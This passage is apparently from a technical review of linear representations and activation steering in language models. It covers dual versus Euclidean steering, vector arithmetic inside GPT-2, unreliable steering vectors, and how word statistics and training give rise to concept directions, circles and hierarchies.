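The matrix *C* appears because a small change Δ in the hidden state changes φ by *C*Δ. Solving *C* *d* = β gives the direction *d* in which to move the hidden state so that φ moves along β. In the example, *d* points along (1, −0.86) at first and along (1, −0.45) at the end, so the hidden state follows a curve. The correct curve depends on the text.

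If every token were equally probable, *C* would equal Σ, and the first step would point along Σ⁻¹β (ignoring α). The earlier method therefore uses the direction suited to uniform next-token probabilities, even though it applies that direction to hidden states that predict *king*.

The term α*I* is needed when a hidden state predicts too few words. If the model gives high probability only to *father* and *uncle*, the unembedding vectors of the likely words do not vary in the direction of *mother*, so *C* *d* = β has no solution. Adding α*I* guarantees a solution. The first few steps then spread probability over more tokens, until female words contribute enough to *C*. Park and colleagues set α to 0.005. A drawback is that α*I* depends on the coordinate system, as a Euclidean steering vector does. The exact method, which omits α*I*, gives the same output probabilities in all equivalent coordinates.

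Dual steering also takes much more computation than adding a fixed vector, because *C* changes at every step. To save time, Park and colleagues used only the 20,000 most probable of the 262,000 tokens in Gemma-3-4B's vocabulary and solved the equation approximately, with 20 iterations of a standard method.

### The optimality theorem

Park and colleagues prove that dual steering changes the output as little as possible, given how far it moves the probe's score. They measure change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

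KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*y*) log [P(*y*) / Q(*y*)],

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Let *h*₀ be the original hidden state, and consider all hidden states with a given score β · *h*. If one of them minimizes the divergence of its output from the original output, its expected vector is φ(*h*₀) + *t*β for some number *t*. The proof is short. The gradient of the divergence with respect to *h* is φ(*h*) − φ(*h*₀). At the minimum it must be perpendicular to every direction that keeps the score fixed, so it is parallel to β.

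The theorem's second part concerns unrelated concepts. Merge each pair into one item, so that *father* and *mother* become "parent", and leave unpaired words such as *friend* as they are. The probabilities of these items form the off-target distribution. Under the assumptions below, the total divergence is

*m*₀ × (divergence for gender) + (divergence of the off-target distribution),

where *m*₀ is the original probability of all paired words together. Fixing the probe's score fixes the divergence for gender, so the hidden state that minimizes the total also changes the off-target distribution least.

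Reversing the order of the two distributions in the divergence replaces *m*₀ with the probability of the paired words after steering. Making those words less likely can then reduce the total. Park and colleagues attribute the leakage to this effect, because Euclidean steering corresponds to minimizing the reversed divergence.

The second part relies on the strong assumption that applying the logistic function to the probe's score gives the correct probability of the concept at every hidden state. Park and colleagues found that this does not quite hold, because steered hidden states usually had a lower probability of the target concept than real texts with the same score.

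The theorem also assumes that the concept has the same odds in every pair. If *mother* is twice as likely as *father* after some text, then *queen* must be twice as likely as *king*. This is stricter than requiring parallel differences, which would allow the odds to be 2 for one pair and 4 for the other. Park and colleagues reply that they need the assumption for the proof, but that dual steering can reduce leakage without it.

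### Tests on words and pictures

For the test on Gemma-3-4B, Park and colleagues used Claude to help compile over 300 word pairs for four concepts. Three were changes of verb form, such as *operate* to *operates*, and the fourth was English to French. The researchers took final hidden states from 10,000 web texts and kept those where the three most probable tokens all belonged to the same side of a concept and had a combined probability of at least 0.7.

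Each concept had two probes: the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states, and the difference between their mean expected unembedding vectors. The second is closely related to a word-pair vector. If the model were certain that the next word was *operate* after one text and *operates* after another, the difference between the two expected vectors would be exactly *u*(operates) − *u*(operate). The main differences are that frequent words count for more and the words don't have to be matched in pairs.

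One of the texts was "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Euclidean steering made third-person verbs more likely, but partway through it shifted much of the probability to the word *to*. Dual steering shifted probability from *maintain* and *operate* to *maintains* and *operates*.

The same mathematics applies to MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with pictures. The caption's vector replaces the hidden state, and the pictures' vectors replace the unembedding vectors. When Park and colleagues steered "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, Euclidean steering first made a picture with both a cat and a dog the best match. Dual steering replaced the picture of a cat with one of a dog, and the picture of a cat beside a bicycle with one of a dog beside a bicycle.

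Both methods raised the target concept's probability to nearly 1. Park and colleagues then measured the total probability of the paired words, the divergence of the off-target distribution, and changes in the ranking of off-target items. In the main comparison, which used the difference between expected vectors, dual steering did better on all three measures.

When Park and colleagues used the difference between mean hidden states, Euclidean steering did about as well on the first two measures for several concepts, although the ranking could still change a good deal. This makes sense because adding a difference between hidden states to a hidden state doesn't mix the two spaces. More generally, Euclidean steering works well when the total probability of the paired words stays roughly constant. This can happen if these words start with nearly all the probability and the added vector raises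 all of them above unrelated words.

The experiments do not show how much dual steering improves on Σ⁻¹, because Park and colleagues compared it only with adding the probe itself.

### Vector arithmetic inside the model

Some evidence suggests that language models add vectors of this kind in their own computations. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward part, which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the hidden state. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used the logit lens to follow the 24-layer model GPT-2 Medium as it answered questions about capitals. When they asked for the capital of Poland, the most probable token was *Poland* up to layer 18, and then the feedforward part of layer 19 changed it to *Warsaw*, which remained the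 most probable token in the later layers.

Merullo and colleagues saved the vector that a feedforward layer added and tested it on meaningless texts, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". Normally the model would continue the pattern with *China*. When they replaced the feedforward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the model predicted *Beijing*. They did the same with a vector for capitalizing words and one for the past tense.

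| Vector | Right answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% |
| Lowercase to uppercase | 53.5% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% |

These rates are low, but each vector came from a single example, and the texts contained no hint of the task. The average rank of the right capital rose from about 10th to 3rd. In about 37% of cases the vector for capitals had no real effect, and sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Such errors would make sense if the vector makes capitals in general more likely. Because the same vector is added for every country, it can give the right answer for *China* only if the hidden state already favours *Beijing* over *Warsaw*.

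Subtracting the capitalization vector produced lowercase words, as one would expect if the direction runs from lowercase to capitalized. In GPT-J, a larger model, the capitalization vector worked well but the other two had weaker effects. Merullo and colleagues found no sign of the mechanism for relations that are not one-to-one, which static word vectors also tend to represent poorly.

They also found that the feedforward parts matter mainly when the model has to recall an answer, and much less when it can copy one from the text. On a task about coloured objects, they removed 24 feedforward parts from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 73%, to 1%, when the model had to produce a capitalized form that was not in the text, but by only 17% when it could copy the word as written.

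Feucht and colleagues' success with analogies in LLaMA-2's hidden states may explain why such vectors work in some cases and not in others. A hidden state for *boat* includes the word's meaning, spelling, part of speech and language. Feucht and colleagues separated some of this information with attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. They summed the weight matrices of 80 heads that copy meanings and multiplied the hidden states by the result. They did the same with 80 heads that copy exact tokens.

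The heads for meaning worked best on relations such as capitals, where analogies in the transformed space were as accurate as the model given five examples in its prompt. The heads for tokens worked best on spelling changes. For analogies such as *coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing*, Feucht and colleagues report about 80% accuracy, compared with about 30% for raw hidden states. Analogies with plural nouns worked in both spaces, but those with verb forms such as *searches* worked only in the token space, perhaps because the final *s* adds little to a verb's meaning.

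The matrices have 4,096 dimensions, but keeping only the 256 strongest did not reduce accuracy, so the rest of the hidden state seems to contribute mostly interference. Steering failed on opposites, as expected for a symmetric relation.

Feucht and colleagues speculate that the vector Merullo and colleagues found for capitals may be the same as the difference between *Athens* and *Greece* in the space for meanings. They did not test this, and they looked for the nearest word rather than steering the output. It is therefore still unknown whether restricting a steering vector to one of these spaces would reduce its side effects.

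### Unreliable steering in inner layers

Most steering research works on inner layers and targets whole behaviours, such as agreeing with the user, instead of single words. A common method, contrastive activation addition, uses questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For each question, it subtracts the hidden state for the answer without the behaviour from the hidden state for the answer with it. It then averages the differences over many questions and adds the average to the hidden states of new texts.

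The results vary a great deal, and a vector that works on average can still push the model the wrong way on some questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines why by testing Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the individual difference vectors pointed in similar directions, and when hidden states for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Seven ways of writing the prompts gave clearly different vectors for the same behaviour, yet these worked about equally well. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each behaviour has a single direction that a good method should find.

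Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as how fast the logit of the desired answer rises relative to the other answer as one adds larger multiples of the vector. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

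|μ|² / (*V*₊ + *V*₋),

where μ is the steering vector and *V*₊ and *V*₋ are the total variances of the hidden states for the two kinds of answer. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. It was still 0.74 after they controlled for differences between layers or between sets of questions. A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variance unexplained.

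A longer vector has a higher ratio and would usually have a larger effect per multiple, so length could explain part of the correlation. But the average cosine between the individual differences and μ does not depend on the length of μ, and it correlated with steerability nearly as strongly (0.63 to 0.82).

To find out what the ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial hidden states by adding up known feature directions, including the target. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed steering vector matched the true direction, but only −0.33 with the number of other active features, and almost none with how much the feature directions overlapped. Steering may therefore often fail because the average difference is a poor estimate of the right direction. But the artificial data were built with a right direction, so they cannot show that one exists in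 a real model. The study is also correlational, and Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test whether steering made the models' writing less fluent.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that the effect of even a good vector depends on the text. If they are right, better estimates would not solve the problem. They keep the assumption that concepts are directions but allow these directions to overlap.

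For a given text, Gao and colleagues define the axis as the difference between a hidden state that expresses the target concept and the original hidden state. The axis is a sum of contributions from several concepts. Suppose the target contributes (0.8, 0.6) and another concept contributes (0.8, −0.6), so the axis is (1.6, 0). The steering vectors (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) both have a cosine of 0.96 with the axis. But their dot products with the target's direction are 0.98 and 0.62, so the first may bring out the concept much sooner than the second.

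With more dimensions, a steering vector can deviate from the axis in many directions. Gao and colleagues summarize these directions with a plane perpendicular to the axis, which gives the hypothesis its name. Deviations into some sectors of the plane help the target concept, while others favour competing concepts. Gao and colleagues prove that the axis does not determine which sectors help, because different combinations of concepts can produce the same axis when a model has more concepts than dimensions.

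The experiments covered 100 concepts in two layers each of Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, and a language model judged the outputs. When the part of the steering vector perpendicular to the axis was reduced, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, and the text also stayed coherent for longer. This matched the prediction, but it is weak evidence because reducing one part of a vector also shortens the whole vector.

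A second test compared pairs of texts for the same concept. If the axis determined the helpful sectors, the concept should appear at similar strengths in texts with similar axes. In Gemma, the correlation between the similarity of the axes and the difference in strength was −0.034, not significantly different from zero. This result fits the hypothesis, but it also fits any theory in which the outcome depends on something other than the axis, and errors by the judge would also weaken the correlation. It does not contradict the 0.76 reported by Bhattarai and Alhanai, who predicted average results for whole sets of questions, not for single texts.

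### Do these failures affect word-pair vectors?

None of these three studies used word pairs, and one of the problems they describe cannot occur in the final layer. A fixed steering vector added there changes the log-odds of two words by the same amount after every text, so it cannot raise the odds of *queen* over *king* after one text and lower them after another. A vector added in an inner layer can do this, because the remaining layers process each text differently. With steering in the final layer, the probabilities still vary with the text, as the examples with *em* and *woman* show, but they can be calculated exactly.

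Poorly aligned differences are a problem here too, but they affect pairs of words instead of texts. If a pair's difference has a negative dot product with the steering vector, steering shifts the odds between its two words the wrong way after every text. A researcher can check this for every pair before running the model. Many pairs would probably fail the check for "thing to part", the one LLaMA-2 concept whose pairs were no better aligned than random ones.

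## Where the directions come from

Models learn shared directions, such as the one for gender, during training, so the directions must come from the way training works, from the text, or from both. To find out which, researchers study models simple enough that they can calculate the vectors training will produce, then look for the same patterns in real models.

### What training does to word pairs

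In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) imagine a miniature language built from yes-or-no concepts. Each combination of values has one token. For example, *queen* is royal and female, and *man* is neither. A text fixes the values of some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the probability of *queen* is the probability that a royal person is female.

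The model learns one vector for each token and one for each kind of text, and applies a softmax to their dot products, as a language model does in its last layer. It has no layers that compute hidden states from words, so any pattern in its vectors must come from the data, the softmax or the training method, and not from the architecture of a real language model.

Suppose that gender is independent of all other concepts and that the model has learned the right probabilities. After any text that leaves gender open, the log-odds of the female word against the male one are then the same number *c* for every pair:

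*h* · (*u*(queen) − *u*(king)) = *h* · (*u*(woman) − *u*(man)) = *c*.

Since this holds for every such hidden state *h*, the two differences are identical within the space that these hidden states span.

This does not cover any text that reveals gender, the kind of text for which a gender vector is most useful. If men and women are equally common, *c* is 0 and both differences are zero in that space. When gender depends directly on *k* other concepts, Jiang and colleagues can prove only that the differences lie in a space of at most 2ᵏ dimensions.

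Their main argument therefore concerns texts that do fix gender. In the miniature language, a text about a woman makes *king* impossible. A softmax cannot output a probability of 0, so training never finishes and keeps pushing the log-odds of *queen* against *king* higher. Write *v* for the difference *queen* minus *king*, *h*₁ for the hidden state after texts about women and *h*₀ for the one after texts about men. The odds of the wrong word, added over both kinds of text, are

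exp(−*h*₁ · *v*) + exp(*h*₀ · *v*).

Gradient descent, the standard training method, reduces this sum by repeatedly moving *v* a small step in the direction of steepest decrease. Suppose *h*₁ is fixed at (1, 1) and *h*₀ at (−1, 1). Increasing the first coordinate of *v* reduces both terms, while changing the second reduces one term and increases the other. Suppose also that *queen* minus *king* starts at (0, 3) and *woman* minus *man* starts at (0, −1), so the two differences point in opposite directions. With very small steps, the first coordinate of each grows while the second moves towards 0. By the time the first coordinates reach 3, the differences are (3, 0.48) and (3, −0.06), and their cosine is 0.98.

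In general, each difference turns towards the direction that separates the two hidden states by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the hidden states, so it is the same for every pair. Jiang and colleagues prove a version in which training changes the hidden states too. In that version, if the vectors start out perpendicular, *h*₁ − *h*₀ ends up pointing the same way as the word differences. Concept vectors and steering vectors would then coincide without whitening, which may be why ordinary angles were fairly sensible in LLaMA-2.

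The proofs treat one concept in isolation and require probabilities of exactly 0. In real text, *king* can follow a passage about a woman. If it does so once for every 99 times that *queen* does, the log-odds settle at 4.6 instead of growing towards infinity. The final difference then depends on the odds for that pair, which may differ from those for other pairs.

### Simulations and a test on LLaMA-2

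Jiang and colleagues checked the whole training process by simulation, using data from random networks of three to seven concepts that influence one another, with conditional probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. The vectors had as many coordinates as there were concepts. After training, the token differences for the same concept had a mean cosine of at least 0.97 at every network size. Cosines between the token differences and the hidden-state differences ranged from 0.97 to 0.99. These results largely held when the researchers left out some tokens or kinds of text, reduced the number of coordinates, or used another training method.

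The argument from equal log-odds cannot explain the result because the concepts in these data were not independent, but gradient descent probably can. The small number of dimensions may also contribute, since a model that has to distinguish 128 tokens in seven dimensions has little room for a separate gender direction in each pair.

The vectors for different concepts were also nearly perpendicular, whether or not one concept influenced the other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because each concept's vectors become long while the dot products between different concepts stay moderate, which makes the cosines small. The vectors become long because a concept's token and hidden-state differences must have a large dot product with each other. If real models behave in the same way, perpendicular concept vectors do not show that the concepts vary independently.

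For LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues took sentences from books in two languages, such as French and Spanish, and averaged the difference between the hidden states for 150 translated pairs. They computed the cosine between this average and each of the 27 word-pair vectors of Park and colleagues. Vectors for the matching or a related pair of languages had higher cosines than the rest. Some alignment is inevitable, as in Park and colleagues' test on French and Spanish passages. The cosines were lower than in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. They attribute this to the complexity of real language and to abstract concepts that may need more than one dimension.

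### Parallelograms from word counts

Parallel differences also appear without a softmax or gradient descent. One can count how often any two words occur near each other in Wikipedia, extract the strongest components of the table of counts with standard linear algebra, and solve analogies with the resulting vectors. Researchers had long looked for the property of the counts that produces these differences. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives exact conditions on how often the words of different pairs must occur together. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the result from words that paraphrase one another, but Fournier and Dunbar reject this explanation. It is harder to explain why ordinary text would have counts with the required properties.

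Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose that words have attributes, and that each attribute affects which words appear nearby by its own factor, whatever the other attributes are. Suppose two words of the same gender appear together 1.2 times as often as chance predicts, and two of different gender 0.8 times as often. For royalty, let the factors be 1.5 and 0.5. *King* and *queen* share royalty but not gender, so their ratio is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The full table is:

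| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| queen | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| man | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| woman | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

If each row is used as the word's vector, *queen* minus *king* is (−0.6, 0.6, −0.2, 0.2) and *woman* minus *man* is (−0.2, 0.2, −0.6, 0.6). The cosine between these differences is only 0.6. Replacing every entry with its logarithm, called the pointwise mutual information of the two words, turns the product of two factors into a sum. Subtracting one royal word from another then removes the part due to royalty. Both differences become (−0.41, 0.41, −0.41, 0.41), so the four words form an exact parallelogram.

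Two coordinates can replace the four. If *king* is (0.74, −0.45), *queen* (0.74, 0.45), *man* (−0.74, −0.45) and *woman* (−0.74, 0.45), the dot products reproduce all the logarithms apart from a constant. Royalty has the larger coordinate because its factors are further apart, so vectors with a single coordinate would keep royalty and lose gender. In general, *d* attributes allow 2ᵈ words but need only *d* coordinates and a constant. The raw ratios need extra coordinates for combinations such as "royal and female", and with these the words no longer form exact parallelograms. Korchinski and colleagues built vectors from Wikipedia, and those based on the logarithms did better on the Google analogy test than those based on the raw ratios, as the theory predicts.

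The same reasoning applies to a language model, with whole texts in place of neighbouring words. Texts about chess or the band Queen are exceptions, because the choice between *queen* and *king* there doesn't depend on gender. Korchinski and colleagues mention words with several meanings, such as *bank*, as a limitation. Such words may be one reason the differences in word2vec are so far from parallel.

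They show that analogies can survive a good deal of random noise. In a simulation with 12 attributes, they kept only 15% of the possible words, which left about 2% of the table, and added noise to the remaining counts. Analogies still worked very well. Independent random errors average out over many words, but a second meaning of *queen* changes many entries together, so its effect may not average out.

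Better support for the theory comes from a 2020 experiment that Korchinski and colleagues cite. Analogies still worked after the researchers deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as *king* and *queen*. Korchinski and colleagues similarly set the entries for such pairs in the Wikipedia table to zero, and accuracy hardly fell. With eight attributes, the male–female pairs account for only 256 of the 65,536 entries in the theoretical table. The difference between *king* and *queen* therefore depends mainly on how each occurs with the rest of the vocabulary, and very little on how they occur with each other.

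### Why months form a circle

An attribute with two values produces one direction. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend the theory to attributes that vary continuously, such as the time of year. They use a result from 2025, by Karkada and other researchers, about what word2vec and similar methods learn. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* appear together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ their separate probabilities. The vectors come from the strongest components of a table with entries

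*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / [½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)].

If two words appear together 1.5 times as often as chance predicts, *M*ᵢⱼ is 0.40, close to the logarithm of 1.5, which is 0.41. The components are the eigenvectors of the table, and each component's eigenvalue measures its strength. A word's coordinate on a component is its entry in the eigenvector multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue.

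Four seasons are enough to produce a circle. Suppose *M* is 0.6 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones. The two strongest components place winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71). A weaker component alternates between 0.22 and −0.22 from one season to the next, and the last has the same value for all four.

The circle appears because *M* depends only on the interval between two seasons. The components of any table with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves. If words that are close in time occur together more often, slow waves tend to be the strongest, and the slowest pair traces a circle. Karkada and colleagues found that the counts for months in Wikipedia fit this description well and decline roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

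Historical years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve, with ripples from the faster waves. For American states, it predicts waves that vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors from Wikipedia and in the hidden states of large language models.

The waves also help explain why linear probes can read dates and places from hidden states. A weighted sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line, and adding faster waves makes it more accurate. With *r* components, the squared error is roughly proportional to 1/*r* for dates and 1/√*r* for places, which have two coordinates.

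As with *king* and *queen*, the direct co-occurrence counts matter little. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from a table of 25,000 words, and vectors with 1,000 coordinates still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. (They left *May*, which is also a verb, out of the plot.) The order can be recovered from other words because many are seasonal. *Ski*, for example, appears more often near *December* than near *August*. Counts for a handful of strongly seasonal words were enough, but counts for the number words from *one* to *seventeen* were not.

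The case of *May* also shows a limit of word statistics, because a static word vector has to combine the month with the verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt made clear that *May* was a month, the circle in a language model became rounder from layer to layer. Their theory does not cover this use of context.

### Taxonomies from coarse to fine

For categories such as animals and plants, the statistical theory needs a tree instead of a line or a circle. Nava and Wyart assume that two words occur together less often the more steps separate them in WordNet. This holds on average in Wikipedia, where they fitted the curve *M* = 1.967 *e*^(−1.235*n*), with *n* the number of steps. On this curve, each further step reduces the average to about 29% of its previous value.

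Take *flower* and *tree*, which are both plants, and *bird* and *fish*, which are both animals. Members of the same category are two steps apart, so their entry is 0.166, while a plant and an animal are four steps apart, with an entry of 0.014. Each word has an entry of 1.967 with itself. The component that separates plants from animals has a strength of

1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.105.

The component that separates *flower* from *tree* has a strength of 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801, as does the one that separates *bird* from *fish*. The broad division is stronger because the similarity within each category adds to its strength but subtracts from that of the finer divisions. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for every regular tree if *M* is positive and decreases with distance. The first component only distinguishes general words from specific ones, and the later components split the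 tree from coarse to fine.

They tested this prediction on the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B and on vectors built from Wikipedia counts. The Gemma test is the most direct evidence about the output layer in this line of research. From WordNet they sampled trees of 15 words, in which each word above the lowest level has two children. For each tree they compared the strongest *k* components of the real vectors with the strongest *k* components predicted by the theory. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and *k*/15 on average for a random space. Both kinds of vector scored well above a baseline that assigned the vectors to words at random, for trees under *organism*, *cognition* and many other words. Gemma's results were similar without whitening, so whitening did not create the pattern.

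However, the baseline is fairly easy to beat, because shuffling over the whole vocabulary replaces 15 related words with 15 unrelated ones. Even if the related words were all equally similar, with no hierarchy, their first component would be nearly constant, like the first component in the theory. Nava and Wyart also computed a stricter baseline that shuffles vectors within each tree, but their main results use the whole-vocabulary one. The organism example is more specific evidence, since Gemma's next components separate plants from animals and then split the smaller groups.

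Nava and Wyart also applied Park and colleagues' test of whether a parent's vector is at right angles to the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. The two were nearly perpendicular when computed from the fitted curve alone, as they were in Gemma. Set inclusion alone does not explain this result, because Nava and Wyart used the version of the test with separate 70% samples, which shuffled vectors fail.

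Nava and Wyart conclude that the right angles need not come from a special mechanism for representing hierarchies. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' theorem, which derives the right angles from what steering requires. Word statistics can explain why a model's vectors nearly meet that requirement. But the angles from the fitted curve were not exactly 90 degrees, even without noise, so the statistics do not guarantee steering without side effects.

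### How often a fact appears in training text

The theories so far use counts from Wikipedia in place of counts from a model's own training data. In 2025, Merullo and other researchers used the real training data to study why a linear map from subject to object works for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their CEOs. Theirs is the only study that Lee and colleagues classify as an empirical analysis of when the linear representation hypothesis holds.

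For each relation, they counted how often subject and object appeared in the same stretch of training text. They also used the linear map to edit the subject's hidden state and measured how often the edit had the intended effect on the model's answer. This score had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the joint count. The correlations with the counts for the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59) were lower. Above a certain average count, the score exceeded 0.9:

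| Model | Training data | Average count needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | the Pile | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | Dolma | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | Dolma | 4,447 |

The two larger models needed fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size. Versions of the OLMo models published from different stages of training followed the same pattern. After the first 41 billion of about 2 trillion training tokens, relations that had appeared often enough usually had a good linear map. This is evidence against the idea that linear maps take a long time to form.

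None of this proves that frequency causes linearity, because nobody retrained the model with different counts. Relations that people write about often differ from rare ones in other ways. A country's capital, for example, usually changes far less often than a company's CEO. Models also know frequent facts better, and that knowledge might be what produces a linear map. One relation suggests that knowledge alone is not enough. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when it had five examples in the prompt, but its linear map scored only 44%. The star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average. A single relation cannot separate the effects of frequency and knowledge in general.

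The researchers also used the linear maps to estimate word counts. A statistical model fitted to OLMo's maps estimated how often an object appeared in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of 10 in 65% of cases, compared with 42% when it used only the probabilities of the answers. For counts of how often a subject and object appeared together, the advantage over guessing the average was much smaller, and it almost disappeared when the researchers fitted the model to GPT-J and tested it on OLMo. The maps therefore carry information about frequency across models, but mostly about the frequency of single words.

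There is also an apparent conflict with the experiments on *king* and *queen* and on the months, where deleting the direct co-occurrences made little difference. The kind of relation may explain the discrepancy. Thousands of words indicate that *queen* is female or that *December* is in winter, so the direct counts are redundant. Very few words besides a CEO's name indicate which company the person runs, so a model may have to learn each such fact from sentences that mention both. Alternatively, the joint count may be a proxy for something else, such as how often the two names appear in similar contexts. Deleting the sentences that mention both names before training a language model would distinguish between these possibilities.

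### Training objective or data

The vectors from Wikipedia counts show that parallelograms, circles and hierarchical splits can arise without gradient descent on next-token predictions. The simulations by Jiang and colleagues show that parallel differences can arise even when attributes are not independent. But the simulations rely on strongly regular data, in which almost every combination of concepts has a token and a text can completely rule out one value of a concept. The objective cannot create a gender direction from a vocabulary in which no two words differ mainly in gender.

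The two explanations predict different results for pairs with unusual odds, such as *king* and *queen* in texts about chess. If the statistics of the text determine the directions, the difference for such a pair should deviate from the others however long training lasts. If the bias of gradient descent dominates, training should align it with the others. In real models, the differences are usually far from parallel, with cosines well below 0.97. This fits the statistical account, with attributes that are not fully independent, better than the gradient descent account. But real training stops long before the limit that the proofs describe, so the modest cosines do not rule out a contribution from gradient descent.

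The statistical account is also incomplete, because its proofs cover only word2vec and similar methods. A language model reads whole texts and could arrange its vectors differently. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models learned simple statistics, such as which pairs of words occur together, before more complex ones. This makes it plausible that the arrangement learned from simple statistics persists, but nobody has proved it for the kind of network that large language models use.

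Some recent theories combine the two accounts. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that training on next-token prediction leads a model to learn the principal components of its data. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* adds an explanation of why some components become easier to read than others. When a model has fewer dimensions than it could use, it favors directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, a direction's priority is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is. The predicted directions were also the easiest to read with linear probes in artificial data, trained networks and pretrained language models. If this is right, the counts of Merullo and the other researchers measure only one of the two factors, and a frequent relation that rarely helps to predict the next word should still be hard to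 read linearly.
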